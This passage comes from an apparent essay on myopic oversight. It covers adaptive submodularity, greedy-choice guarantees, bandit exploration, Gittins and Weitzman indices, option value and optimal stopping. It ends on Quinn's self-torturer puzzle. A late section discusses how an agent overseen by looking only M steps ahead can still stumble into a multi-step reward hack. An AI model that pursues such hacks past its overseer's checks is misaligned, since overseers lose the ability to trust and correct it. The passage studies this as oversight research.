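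The algorithm plans each drone's moves for the whole task, working backwards from the last step. The greedy part works because one drone's movements never limit another's. Within a single drone's flight, each move does limit the next, so the algorithm relies on forecasts. Those forecasts are manageable because the reward depends only on the drones' current positions, so covering an object again an hour later earns full credit.

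## When results are seen along the way: adaptive submodularity

The charity in the food bank example knew in advance how many households each site would reach. But an agent often learns what a step achieved only after taking it, and can use the result to choose the next one. Suppose a team can install two sensors, one after the other, at any of three sites. Each sensor independently has a 50% chance of failing, and the team sees whether the first one works before choosing a site for the second. A working sensor at site A covers 10 square kilometres. One at B covers 8 of the same 10, and one at C covers 6 elsewhere.

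| Site | Expected gain at the start | After A works | After A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A greedy team starts with A, then installs C if A works and B if it fails. It covers 5 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 8.5 square kilometres on average. The best pair chosen in advance, A and C, averages 8.

### Ratings that depend on what the agent has seen

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the theory of diminishing returns to tasks like this. Each available item, such as a sensor site, has a hidden state, such as "works" or "fails", which the agent discovers by choosing the item. The states may depend on one another, and the overseer knows the probability of each combination. We write ψ for the observations so far, which are the chosen items and their states. A policy π assigns a next item to every possible ψ, so we can draw it as a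 decision tree that branches on what the agent sees. The value *f* depends on the chosen items and the hidden states, and f_avg(π) is the policy's average value over those states.

The overseer rates a step *x* by its expected marginal gain given the observations:

Δ(x | ψ) = E[ f(items in ψ and x) − f(items in ψ) | ψ ].

The goal is adaptive monotone if Δ(x | ψ) ≥ 0 for every ψ that can occur, so that no step is harmful on average. It is adaptive submodular if

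Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ.

In other words, no result, good or bad, may raise the rating of a step the agent hasn't taken. In the table, B's rating of 4 drops to 0 if A works and stays the same if A fails. Golovin and Krause prove that both conditions hold whenever the states are independent and value is a monotone submodular function of the chosen items paired with their states. Their proof also covers sensors that fail partially.

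The property can fail if the states are related. Suppose the sensors come from a single batch, and either all of them work or none do. The second sensor then has a 50% chance of working at first and a 100% chance once the first one works, so its rating rises. The value still has diminishing returns in each of the two cases, but that weaker condition isn't enough to guarantee the property. The theory also leaves out steps that change the hidden states, such as repairing a broken sensor.

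### The 63% guarantee for policies

If the goal is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, a greedy agent gets at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of steps, even though the best policy may plan ahead and react to everything it sees.

The proof for food banks also works when we replace sets of steps with policies. Let π_i be the greedy agent's first *i* steps and π\* the best policy of *k* steps. Suppose an agent follows π_i, forgets what it saw, and then follows π\* from the beginning.

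1. **The combined policy is worth at least as much as π\*.** It chooses the same items as an agent that follows π\* first and π_i second, and by adaptive monotonicity the extra steps don't lower the expected value.
2. **After observations ψ, the π\* part adds at most the sum of w(x) × Δ(x | ψ), where w(x) is the probability that it takes step x.** By the time the agent takes *x*, it has seen everything in ψ and perhaps more, so adaptive submodularity limits the expected gain to Δ(x | ψ).
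3. **This sum is at most *k* times the greedy agent's next expected gain.** The probabilities add up to at most *k*, and the greedy agent takes the step with the highest rating.

Averaging over ψ gives the earlier inequality with f_avg in place of *f*, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The overseer can again bound the best result by adding up ratings. The second line implies that, whatever the agent has seen, no policy can add more on average in *k* further steps than the sum of the *k* highest current ratings. For the sensors, that sum is 5 + 4 = 9 at the start, so the greedy team's average of 8.5 is at least 94% of the best possible average.

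The guarantee tolerates some error in the overseer's beliefs. If the probability the overseer assigns to each combination of states is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, and no step ever lowers the value, the greedy agent still gets at least 49% of the best value. Errors of a fixed size again lower the guarantee by an amount proportional to the number of steps.

Adaptive submodularity also saves work, because an option's old rating is an upper limit on its current one. The overseer can start by re-rating the option with the highest old rating. If its new rating is still higher than every other option's old rating, the overseer can choose it without re-rating the others. When Golovin and Krause chose among 357 traffic sensors on a California highway, this shortcut made the calculation 30 to 38 times faster.

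*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) lets the agent choose several items in each round and see their states together, instead of seeing a result after every step. With *n* items and *k* steps, a number of rounds proportional to log *n* × log *k* is enough to guarantee almost 63% of the best value. If the number of rounds grows more slowly than log *n*, no policy can guarantee any fixed share of that value. The batch size also has to vary, because with a fixed size *r*, the guaranteed share can shrink roughly in proportion to log²(*r*)/*r*.

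### Narrowing down a diagnosis

Suppose a patient has one of eight equally probable illnesses, and each available test gives a definite yes or no for each illness. Let *f* be the total initial probability of the illnesses that the doctor has ruled out. If the remaining illnesses that would give a yes have total initial probability *a*, and those that would give a no have *b*, the test's expected gain is

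2ab/(a + b).

A test that splits the eight illnesses into two groups of four scores 0.5, and a test for one particular illness scores about 0.22. As the doctor rules out illnesses, *a* and *b* can only shrink, and the score never rises when they shrink. The goal is therefore adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause prove that this also holds for tests with more than two outcomes.

Whether adaptive submodularity holds depends on how a question's value is measured. Many systems instead rate a question by its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an even yes-or-no question. The test for one particular illness yields about 0.54 bits when all eight are possible, but a full bit once only that illness and one other remain. Because this value can rise as results come in, information gain isn't adaptive submodular even when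 the tests are perfect. The average initial probability of the illnesses ruled out by the same test drops from 0.22 to 0.125.

Reacting to results helps far more in diagnosis than it did with the sensors. When sensors fail independently, the best fixed list always achieves at least 63% of what the best policy achieves. But to find a threshold on a scale of 1,000 points, repeatedly halving the range takes about 10 tests, while any fixed order takes at least 125 on average.

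A doctor usually wants to reach a certain diagnosis with as few tests as possible, and the bound for this goal has a troubled history. Golovin and Krause first claimed that greedy choice takes at most a logarithmic factor more steps than the best policy. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. Golovin and Krause then proved a bound with the square of the logarithm, under stronger versions of both conditions, and left the original claim as an open problem. Esfandiari and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound under the ordinary conditions. If the best policy takes *c* steps on average, greedy choice takes at most

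(c + 1) × ln(nQ/η) + 1,

where *n* is the number of items, *Q* is the target value, and η is the smallest amount by which an unfinished task can fall short of it. For 1,000 equally probable illnesses, 1,000 tests and a best policy that takes 10 tests, the squared bound allows 625 tests and the newer one 153. Other researchers had already proved logarithmic bounds for this particular kind of diagnosis, so the newer result matters most for other tasks.

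The two papers also disagree about whether an overseer can stop counting progress once there is "enough". Golovin and Krause state that capping *f* at a fixed level preserves adaptive submodularity, and Esfandiari and colleagues state that it doesn't. A simple example shows that Esfandiari and colleagues are right. A household orders firewood from a supplier who is equally likely to be reliable or erratic. A reliable supplier brings 1 tonne, an erratic one brings either 2 tonnes or nothing with equal probability, and a phone call reveals which kind this supplier is. The expected delivery is 1 tonne whatever the call reveals. But if the household can use only 1 tonne, the expected usable amount is 0.75 tonnes before the call and 1 tonne after the household learns that the supplier is reliable. With the cap, new information can raise the order's expected benefit, which adaptive submodularity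 doesn't allow.

### A map and 100 chests

Suppose one of 100 chests holds a prize worth 1, and each chest is equally likely to hold it. A map shows which chest holds the prize but has no value itself. The agent can take two steps. The best policy reads the map and then opens the right chest, for a value of 1.

An overseer who rates progress gives the map 0 and each chest 0.01, so a greedy agent opens a chest. If it is empty, the other chests rise to 1/99 and the map stays at 0, so the agent opens another chest. Its expected value is 0.02. Every rating was correct, and no step did any harm. The violated inequality is the one for adaptive submodularity:

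Δ(chest 17 | nothing seen) = 0.01 < 1 = Δ(chest 17 | the map shows chest 17).

The proof therefore fails at its second line. The best policy always reads the map and opens each chest with probability 0.01. The second line would limit the policy's value to 1 × 0 + 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, but its actual value is 1.

An overseer who tested only fixed lists of steps would not detect the problem with greedy choice. The map is useful only to an agent that can change its next step after reading it, so a fixed list has an expected value of 0.01 for each chest on it, with or without the map. Because these values add up, greedy choice finds the best fixed list.

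The overseer could instead rate steps by how much they narrow down the prize's location, as in the diagnosis example. Reading the map would then score 0.99 and opening a chest about 0.02, so the agent would read the map first. But once the location is known, opening the chest would score 0, so the overseer would still need another rating to make the agent collect the prize.

Looking two steps ahead solves the problem of the chests, but Golovin and Krause prove that no efficient method works for all such tasks. Their proof uses treasure hunts in which the states of certain groups of items jointly encode the treasure's location in a way that is hard to decode. As with the chests, the objective is additive for every combination of hidden states. Even so, the share of the best value that an efficient algorithm can guarantee must shrink almost as fast as 1 divided by the number of items. Giving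 the algorithm ten times as many steps as the optimal policy raises this limit only tenfold. The proof relies on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP but still widely believed.

### Partial failures of the condition

Between the sensors and the chests are tasks where news can raise a rating, but only moderately. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure this with the adaptive submodularity ratio, which extends Das and Kempe's ratio for sets. It is the smallest value, over the observations ψ that can occur during the task and all policies π of at most *k* steps, of

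(the sum of w(x) × Δ(x | ψ)) / (the expected gain from following π after ψ).

The numerator is the limit from the second line of the proof. The ratio is always 1 if the goal is adaptive submodular. If the goal is adaptive monotone, greedy choice gets at least 1 − e^(−ratio) of the best value. The ratio for the map and chests is 0.01, so greedy choice is guaranteed only about 1% of the best value.

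Suppose exactly one of two advertisements will reach a customer, with equal probability. If the first one fails, the second one's rating rises from 0.5 to 1. Showing one and then, if necessary, the other has a value of 1, while the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The ratio is 0.75, which gives a guarantee of 53%. Fujii and Sakaue prove that the ratio is at least (k + 1)/(2k) for a broad class of advertising models, and that this is the best possible bound. Greedy choice therefore achieves at least 39% of the best value, however many advertisements the agent shows. Earlier theory would have given 63%, because the objective in these models has diminishing returns for fixed sets, but only in comparison with other fixed sets.

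### Language models that choose questions

A language model often has to ask a person questions before it can give a useful answer. Several recent systems choose these questions greedily by expected information gain. They differ in how they estimate the gain and in how well their theory supports choosing greedily.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on past questions and answers to predict a new person's replies. For each candidate question, the system simulates possible replies and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about a set of target questions. They tested it on opinion polls, school mathematics and a version of Twenty Questions with 800 objects. In each trial, the system chose from 20 questions and predicted the answers to 5 others.

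Greedy choice beat random choice on all three tasks, and its advantage was greatest when few people or objects shared the correct answer. Planning ahead beat greedy choice in every comparison. For each of the most promising questions, the planner simulated the rest of the conversation with greedy choices, then asked the question with the highest average total gain. This amounts to forecast approval with the greedy policy as the continuation.

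These ratings are only as accurate as the model's predictions. With the original, untrained Llama model, choosing questions greedily in Twenty Questions made accuracy on the hardest targets almost 15% lower than choosing them at random. The 63% guarantee applies to the information the model expects to gain, so it doesn't rule out this failure. Wang and colleagues also assume diminishing returns without proving them, and note that imperfect training can break the assumption. They support it with curves in which uncertainty falls more slowly as more questions are asked. I think this is weak evidence, because the curves average over thousands of trials, while the assumption has to hold for every question and every set of earlier questions.

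*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) applies a similar method to surveys, where the system also chooses which people to ask. A language model rates the questions, and a second model fills in the answers of people the system didn't ask. On a US election survey, with 10% of respondents questioned in each round, the method's accuracy after four rounds was 12.6% higher than the strongest baseline's. The paper also compares greedy choice with a planner that simulated three continuations for each of the ten best questions. The table gives the accuracy of both after four rounds. The "hardest" respondents are those whose own answers would improve the predictions most.

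| Share of people asked per round | Everyone: greedy / planning | Hardest 10%: greedy / planning | Hardest 5%: greedy / planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% / 48.5% | 35.6% / 37.2% | 32.2% / 33.6% |
| 30% | 50.0% / 49.9% | 44.1% / 46.4% | 43.2% / 44.3% |
| 50% | 50.7% / 50.7% | 54.5% / 54.7% | 56.1% / 54.2% |

Planning made almost no difference overall. It helped a little with the hardest respondents when the system could ask few people, but not consistently when it could ask half of them. Ding and colleagues conclude that planning isn't worth the computation, and cite their proof that greedy choice is near-optimal. But the proof assumes diminishing returns, and the planner was noisy because it simulated only three continuations per question. The result is good evidence against planning with so few simulations on short surveys, but much weaker evidence against planning in general.

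In *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026), diminishing returns follow from an assumption about the answers. A language model lists what it needs to find out, such as whether a patient's headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. It then proposes questions and labels each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely under each of those possibilities. An ordinary program turns the labels into probabilities, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the probabilities after each reply. The system outperformed the baselines by 14.6% on detective cases, 38.5% on puzzles and 30.5% on clinical diagnosis.

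Echarghaoui and colleagues assume that once we know the true situation, knowing the answer to one question doesn't help us predict the answer to another. Under this assumption, a fixed set of questions can't yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone, and choosing questions greedily yields at least 63% as much information as the best fixed set. A patient who exaggerates every symptom would violate the assumption, because the exaggeration links the answers. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't compare greedy choice with the best policy that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The proof doesn't extend to that comparison because a question's value in bits can rise after an informative answer, as in the example of the eight illnesses.

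Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, avoid this limitation by changing the rating, although their system reads medical images and isn't a language model. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has exactly one of two findings, and all four combinations are equally common. Either finding alone leaves the chance of disease at 50%, so its information gain is 0. *ReCAP* instead counts pairs of cases with different diagnoses, and rates a finding by how many of these pairs it eliminates. The first finding eliminates three of the four pairs and the second eliminates the last, so the first finding gets credit before anyone sees the second. The researchers prove that this objective is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, provided that checking the same finding in the same image always gives the same result.

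The best policy could be calculated exactly for a set of knee X-rays with ten possible findings. Greedy choice came within 0.25% of the best value with exact ratings and reached at least 98.9% of it with learned ratings. In a simulation with eight findings, two of which were informative only together, greedy choice by information gain reached 37% to 66% of the best possible information gain when it could check two to seven findings. Greedy choice with the new rating always reached the optimum of its own objective. It was less accurate than information gain when it could check only one finding (51% against 62%), because it used that check on one of the pair. It also did worse when the two findings interacted weakly or not at all, because it still tended to check one of them first.

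## Steps that bring information and steps that cannot be undone

The map to the 100 chests had a rating of 0 because it offered only information. The same problem arises whenever an agent chooses repeatedly between something familiar and something untried. Researchers call these bandit problems, after the slot machine. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. An untried option gives either 0.9 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which.

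An overseer who rates immediate expected reward gives the safe option 0.5 and the untried one 0.45. Over ten rounds, a myopic agent therefore earns 5.0. An agent that tries the unknown once, then keeps whichever option is better, earns on average

0.45 + 9 × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5) = 6.75.

The myopic agent's ratings are correct in every round, and they never change, because payments from the safe option carry no information about the other one. If the untried option is the good one, the agent loses 0.4 per round for as long as the task lasts. Trying it is worthwhile even with only two rounds, where the expected total is 1.15, against 1.0 for choosing the safe option twice.

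Forecast approval fixes this failure if the state includes what the agent knows. The overseer only has to forecast the behaviour of a myopic agent, which after a single try would stay with the new option if it yielded 0.9 and go back to the safe one if it yielded 0. Under a correct forecast of this behaviour, trying the unknown option has a value of 6.75 and the safe option has a value of 5.0. If only the second try revealed what the new option yields, the overseer would need a second round of policy improvement.

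### Settling on the wrong price

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's possible prices as options of this kind. The seller learns how customers respond to a price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), the optimal policy eventually stops experimenting and settles on one price, which may be the wrong one. Andrew McLennan later showed that this can happen even if the seller can choose any price in a range.

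These sellers discount later profits, so they can sometimes do best by not learning more. In the example with two options, suppose the rounds never end but each counts for less than a fifth as much as the one before. The expected loss from trying the unknown option is then greater than the expected gain. An agent that stays with an inferior option forever is therefore not necessarily myopic.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a myopic seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which one. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under the second, so the best prices are 0.78 and 1.33. At a price of 1, both curves predict a sale half the time, so sales at that price give no evidence for either. A seller who thinks the second curve has a probability of 2/3 considers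 1 the best price, so the seller keeps charging it and learns nothing.

The seller can also reach this trap gradually. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both demand curves are straight lines, the seller's belief can approach 2/3 from either side but never cross it. If the seller starts at 50% and the second curve is true, the price always converges to 1. If the first curve is true, their formula gives a 50% chance of the same result. Overall, the seller has a 75% chance of never finding the right price and eventually losing 6% to 8% of the possible profit on each customer.

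Occasional experiments solve the problem. In one version, the seller charges 0.5 whenever its belief is within 0.3 of the trap. At the trap, this looks like a bad step because it lowers the expected revenue from that customer from 0.5 to 0.375. But over 2,000 simulated customers, the seller's initial ignorance cost it only about the ideal profit from four customers. At the loss rates above, the myopic seller would lose the profit from about 100.

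Some myopic sellers avoid getting stuck. With two S-shaped demand curves, the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changed. This skipped the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learned the truth quickly without deliberately experimenting.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition that separates the two cases when the learner has a finite list of possible reward functions. Their greedy learner picks the function that best fits the rewards so far, then takes the option that is best under that function. It can get stuck if the list contains a decoy, which is a false reward function that has the correct reward for an inferior option but makes that option look best. For example, suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for a safe option and 0.9 for an untried one. A function with rewards of 0.5 for the safe option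 and 0 for the untried one is a decoy, because an agent that keeps choosing the safe option never sees a result that contradicts it.

If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one noisy sample of each option, it has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the decoy's option for ever. Without a decoy, its expected total loss grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. For example, an agent that knew the two payments added up to either 0.5 or 1.4 would still face the decoy. If it knew the total was 1.4, it could work out the untried payment from the safe one. Slivkins and colleagues give greedy choice little credit for succeeding when there is no decoy, since almost any sensible method would succeed too.

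### When variety does the exploring

A doctor who always gives each patient the treatment that looks best may still learn about every treatment, because patients differ. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved this for two treatments, assuming that patients' measured characteristics are drawn independently from the same distribution and that each treatment's average effect is a weighted sum of these characteristics, with unknown weights. They also assumed that the characteristics and weights are bounded and that few patients are close to the point where both treatments work equally well.

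The crucial assumption is covariate diversity. For every list of weights *u*, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ]

must be at least some fixed positive number. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients for whom one treatment looks at least as good as the other, when *u* is the difference between their estimated weights. The eigenvalue condition requires those patients to vary in every direction. So whatever the doctor currently believes, each treatment goes to a varied group of patients, and the doctor can correct any error in its estimated weights. The doctor's total shortfall compared with somebody who knew the true weights then grows only logarithmically, the best rate any method can achieve here.

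This condition can fail if each treatment also has an unknown baseline effect that is the same for everybody. The doctor may then believe that one treatment is worse for every patient, so no patient receives it. With more than two treatments, or without enough diversity, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some positive probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving fast enough, and begins to experiment only if they are not.

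In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the options' characteristics, then add a little random noise to each characteristic. If a single set of weights applies to every option, a greedy learner needs no initial data. Over *T* rounds with *d* characteristics and noise of standard deviation σ, its total shortfall is at most about √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, though slowly if the noise is small.

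If each option has its own weights, the learner first needs some observations of every option. How many it needs depends on the noise and the size of the weights, but not on the length of the task. Kannan and colleagues show that in some simple cases, a learner with too few observations has a constant chance of losing a fixed amount per round forever. Someone therefore has to approve a few steps that don't look best, but only at the start.

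Both papers were partly motivated by ethics. Giving a patient a treatment that looks worse, so that later patients benefit, is hard to justify to that patient. The doctor doesn't have to give such treatments when the diversity condition holds. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) found that greedy choice almost matches the best rate any other method could achieve on the same problem. Greedy choice also has some practical support. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which it beat a wide range of other methods on more than 400.

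Linearity also matters because it means every patient provides evidence about the same few weights. Slivkins and colleagues find that when the overseer knows only that similar patients respond similarly, greedy choice fails on almost all problems, however varied the patients are.

### Opening boxes in the right order

Where circumstances don't vary enough, a better rating can make an agent explore. The economist Martin Weitzman found such a rating in 1979 for a problem about boxes. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with an agent that already has a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two other boxes for 1 each, but can keep only one prize.

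| Box | Prize | Expected improvement on 10, after the cost | Weitzman's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 or 0, with equal odds | ½ × 4 − 1 = 1 | 12 |
| B | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 | 13 |

An overseer who looks one step ahead rates A higher. The agent opens A, then B if A is empty, and gets 11.3 on average. Opening B first gives 11.4. The difference is small here, but in other examples it can be arbitrarily large.

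A box's index, *G*, is the prize the agent would need to have already for opening the box just to break even. If *v* is the unknown prize and *c* the cost, then

E[ max(v − G, 0) ] = c.

Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop once the best prize found so far is higher than every remaining index. A box's index doesn't depend on the other boxes, so the overseer can rate each box separately. The agent then only has to choose the highest rating.

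We can see why this is optimal by imagining a sponsor who pays the cost of each box the agent opens. In return, the sponsor takes the excess whenever the agent keeps a prize worth more than its box's index. By the definition of the index, the sponsor breaks even on average if the agent always keeps such prizes, and loses on average if the agent sometimes doesn't. The agent therefore can't do better alone than with the sponsor.

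With the sponsor, opening boxes is free, and each prize is worth *v* or *G* to the agent, whichever is smaller. Box A is worth 12 or 0, and box B is worth 13 or 0. Even an agent that opened everything and took the best would average only

1/5 × 13 + 4/5 × (½ × 12 + ½ × 10) = 11.4.

Weitzman's rule achieves this without a sponsor. When the agent finds a prize above the index of the box it just opened, it stops and keeps the prize, because no remaining box has a higher index than that one. The imaginary sponsor breaks even, and no other box would have been worth more under the sponsor's terms. An agent that opens A first goes wrong when A contains 14 and B contains 18. It stops and keeps A, which is worth 12 under those terms, although B is worth 13. This loss of 1 happens one time in ten, which accounts for the missing 0.1.

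The same index works in some larger problems. Scully and Terenin report that when an agent may keep several prizes, subject to rules about which can go together, it can often run a greedy algorithm with indices in place of known values. For a broad class of greedy algorithms, this guarantees the same share of the best possible value as when all the prizes are known.

### The Gittins index

John Gittins and David Jones had already solved a more general problem in 1974. In their problem, an agent chooses one of several independent options in each round, forever. The chosen option pays a reward and may change, while the others stay as they were. Later rewards count less, by a factor of γ per round.

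An option's Gittins index is the fixed payment per round, *m*, that would make the agent indifferent between two offers. One is to receive *m* for ever. The other is to start with the option and keep the right to switch to *m* for ever at any later time. For the untried option in the bandit example, this means

m/(1 − γ) = 0.45 + γ/(1 − γ) × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × m), so m = 0.45/(1 − γ/2).

The index is 0.45, the myopic rating, when γ is 0, and about 0.82 when γ is 0.9. Because 0.82 is far above the safe option's 0.5, an agent that picks the highest index tries the unknown option. The agent stays with it if the result is 0.9, which raises the index to 0.9, and goes back to the safe option if the result is 0, which lowers the index to 0.

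The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* call the index a fair charge, the highest fee per play at which the option is still worth playing. This suggests a proof much like the one for boxes. Suppose a casino charges the agent this fee, lowers it to match the index whenever the index falls below it, and never raises it. The agent's expected rewards then can't exceed the fees it expects to pay, and the two are equal only if the agent never leaves an option whose index is above its current fee.

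An option's fee never rises from one play to the next. Early payments count most, so the discounted total of the fees is largest when the agent pays the highest fees first, as it does if it always chooses the option with the highest index. Such an agent also never leaves an option whose index is above its fee, so its rewards equal the fees on average, and no policy can do better.

Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, also proved that the best achievable total is submodular in the set of available options, so an extra option helps less when the agent already has more of them. If no project makes a loss, an overseer who can keep only *k* projects available could therefore choose them greedily, each time adding the project that raises the total most, and get at least 63% of the value of the best set.

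Valuable information isn't always worth its price. *Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) describes a company that earns 10 a year and can give up five years of profit for a 50% chance of raising it to 11. The average long-run gain is only 0.5 a year. The company should do this only if γ⁵ × 10.5 is more than 10, where γ is the value it places on next year's profit as a fraction of this year's. This requires γ to be more than 0.99.

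### What breaks the index

The proof relies on unused options staying the same. Suppose an agent has two days and two jobs that take a day each. One pays 10 on either day, and the other pays 9 but only today. The agent earns 10 if it starts with the higher-paying job and 19 if it starts with the other. A rating based only on the job that pays 10 can't account for this, because the reason to postpone that job is that the other one is about to disappear. Researchers call options "restless" if they change while unused. An extension called the Whittle index often gives good policies for them, but its guarantees are generally much weaker.

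A fixed deadline makes every option "restless", meaning that its rating can change even when the agent doesn't choose it. The untried option's rating falls as the deadline approaches. With ten rounds left, it is worth trying instead of a safe payment of up to about 0.82, but with one round left, it is worth trying only if the safe payment is below 0.45.

*Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) proves that no index is optimal for all problems with switching costs, even if every switch costs the same. Suppose a worker is deciding whether to leave a job. A high cost of returning is a reason to stay if the alternative might turn out badly, but it doesn't matter if the alternative is certain to be better, because the worker will never return. The current job would therefore need a different index for each alternative, but an index can depend only on the job itself. Weitzman's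 boxes avoid this problem because the agent pays for each box only once and can return to its prize for free.

The problem is harder if the agent can take a box without opening it first. Box A has an average prize of 7. If the agent's alternative is worth less than 2, taking A unopened is better than paying 1 to look inside. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, looking first is better. The right way to use A therefore depends on the other boxes, and Scully and Terenin note that finding the optimal policy becomes NP-hard. The index is still useful, since most known approximate methods rely on it.

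### Keeping an option open

In bandit problems, an agent benefits from trying things early. But waiting may be better if a step can't be undone and more information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The consequences here are uncertain when the agent has to choose, whereas the overseer could have worked out in advance where the dead end in the maze would lead.

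Suppose a council can build on a valley. If it builds, the valley will be worth 5 in each of two decades. If it leaves the valley alone, the valley will be worth 4 in the first decade and either 8 or 0 in the second, with equal odds, depending on whether visitors come. The council will know which by the start of the second decade.

| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
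| Build now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait, then build whatever happens | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Wait, then decide after the news | 4 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5 | 10.5 |

Waiting loses 1 in the first decade. The difference between the last two rows, 1.5, is what Arrow and Fisher called the quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to act on later information. It is larger than the loss, so the council should wait. The calculation uses only averages, so this conclusion does not depend on a dislike of risk.

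An overseer who rates immediate results approves building, at 5 against 4 for waiting. An overseer who forecasts both decades but uses the valley's average future value of 4 also approves building. This overseer expects the council to build in the second decade anyway, and so rates waiting at 9. The forecast has to include the council's ability to change its plan after the news to give the right answer.

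The council should build now if it could later restore the valley for free, since that would be worth 5 + 6.5 = 11.5. Banning irreversible steps would also be wrong, because if building were worth 6 per decade, building at once would bring 12 and waiting only 11. An overseer can therefore reasonably pause an irreversible step to examine it, but has to compare what the agent might learn with the value lost by waiting.

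The source of the information also matters. If the council could learn the valley's future value only by building on part of it, it would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 9. If benefits are proportional to area, building on a tenth would be worth 4.1 in the first decade and an average of 6.35 in the second, for a total of 10.45. Building everywhere is worth 10, so the best first step is a small one that cannot be undone.

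### Knowing when to stop

In some tasks the agent only has to decide when to stop, and looking one step ahead can be enough. McMillan and Rothschild describe the classical version, in which a searcher pays a fixed cost for each new random offer. Suppose a homeowner gets offers spread evenly between 0 and 100, each new offer costs 2 to obtain, and earlier offers stay open. If the best offer so far is *y*, one more offer improves it on average by

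(100 − y)²/200.

This equals the cost of 2 when *y* is 80. An owner who looks one step ahead therefore accepts the first offer of 80 or more. On average, the owner sees five offers, at a total cost of 10, and accepts one worth 90, which leaves 80.

No policy does better, because the best offer so far can never fall. Once another offer isn't worth its cost, it never will be again. Statisticians call this the monotone case, meaning that once stopping is at least as good as taking exactly one more step, it remains so at every later stage, whatever happens in between. When the number of steps is limited, the proof is short. Once the condition holds, every further step has an expected gain of zero or less, so no sequence of further steps can have a positive expected gain. Before that, taking one step and then stopping is better than stopping immediately. Without a limit, the proof needs additional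 technical conditions.

If offers expire immediately, the condition fails. An owner with an offer of 60 expects the next one to be worth 50 and to cost 2, so looking one step ahead favours accepting. But if the owner refuses and the next offer is 10, searching becomes worthwhile again. An owner who looks one step ahead accepts anything from 48 upwards and ends up with about 70 on average, whereas holding out for at least 80 would still bring an average of 80.

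The half-bridges fail in the opposite way. If each half costs 1, the overseer stops the project immediately because the first half adds nothing, although the second would have been worth 10.

Weitzman's boxes are partly monotone. The best prize found so far can't fall, so an agent that looks one step ahead always decides correctly whether to open another box, and can only be wrong about which one to open.

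### When looking further ahead is worse

An overseer who extends the forecast from one step to two can make the outcome worse. In the three-step task by Farquhar and colleagues described earlier, this change lowers the agent's total from 91 to −91. They describe the more short-sighted agent as lucky, since the path that looks good at first also happens to be good in the long run. Only looking ahead to the end is sure to give the best total.

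The example also limits what they can prove about safety. An agent that looks *M* steps ahead can still carry out a reward hack that takes more than *M* steps, because the first steps may happen to earn a high reward within *M* steps. After taking them for that reward, the agent might be close enough to find the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks, and highly unlikely in the real world, where hacks that look good over a long period are hard to find without planning.

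## Approvals that go in circles or shift over time

The guarantees so far assume that the overseer has one fixed ranking of outcomes and that every rating fits it. Christiano's claim about Hugh also depends on this, since it applies only if Hugh is coherent. But a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A committee's judgments can form the same kind of loop even if each member's are consistent. An overseer's judgments may also change over time, sometimes because of the steps they approved.

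### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), an essay first published in 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a person who wears a device that applies an electric current to the body. It has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week, the person may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move back down. Before each decision the person can try out all the settings, so they know how much each one hurts. The puzzle has three premises:

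1. The person can't feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. The person cares only about money and comfort. Stopping at any setting is therefore worse than stopping one setting higher with another $10,000.
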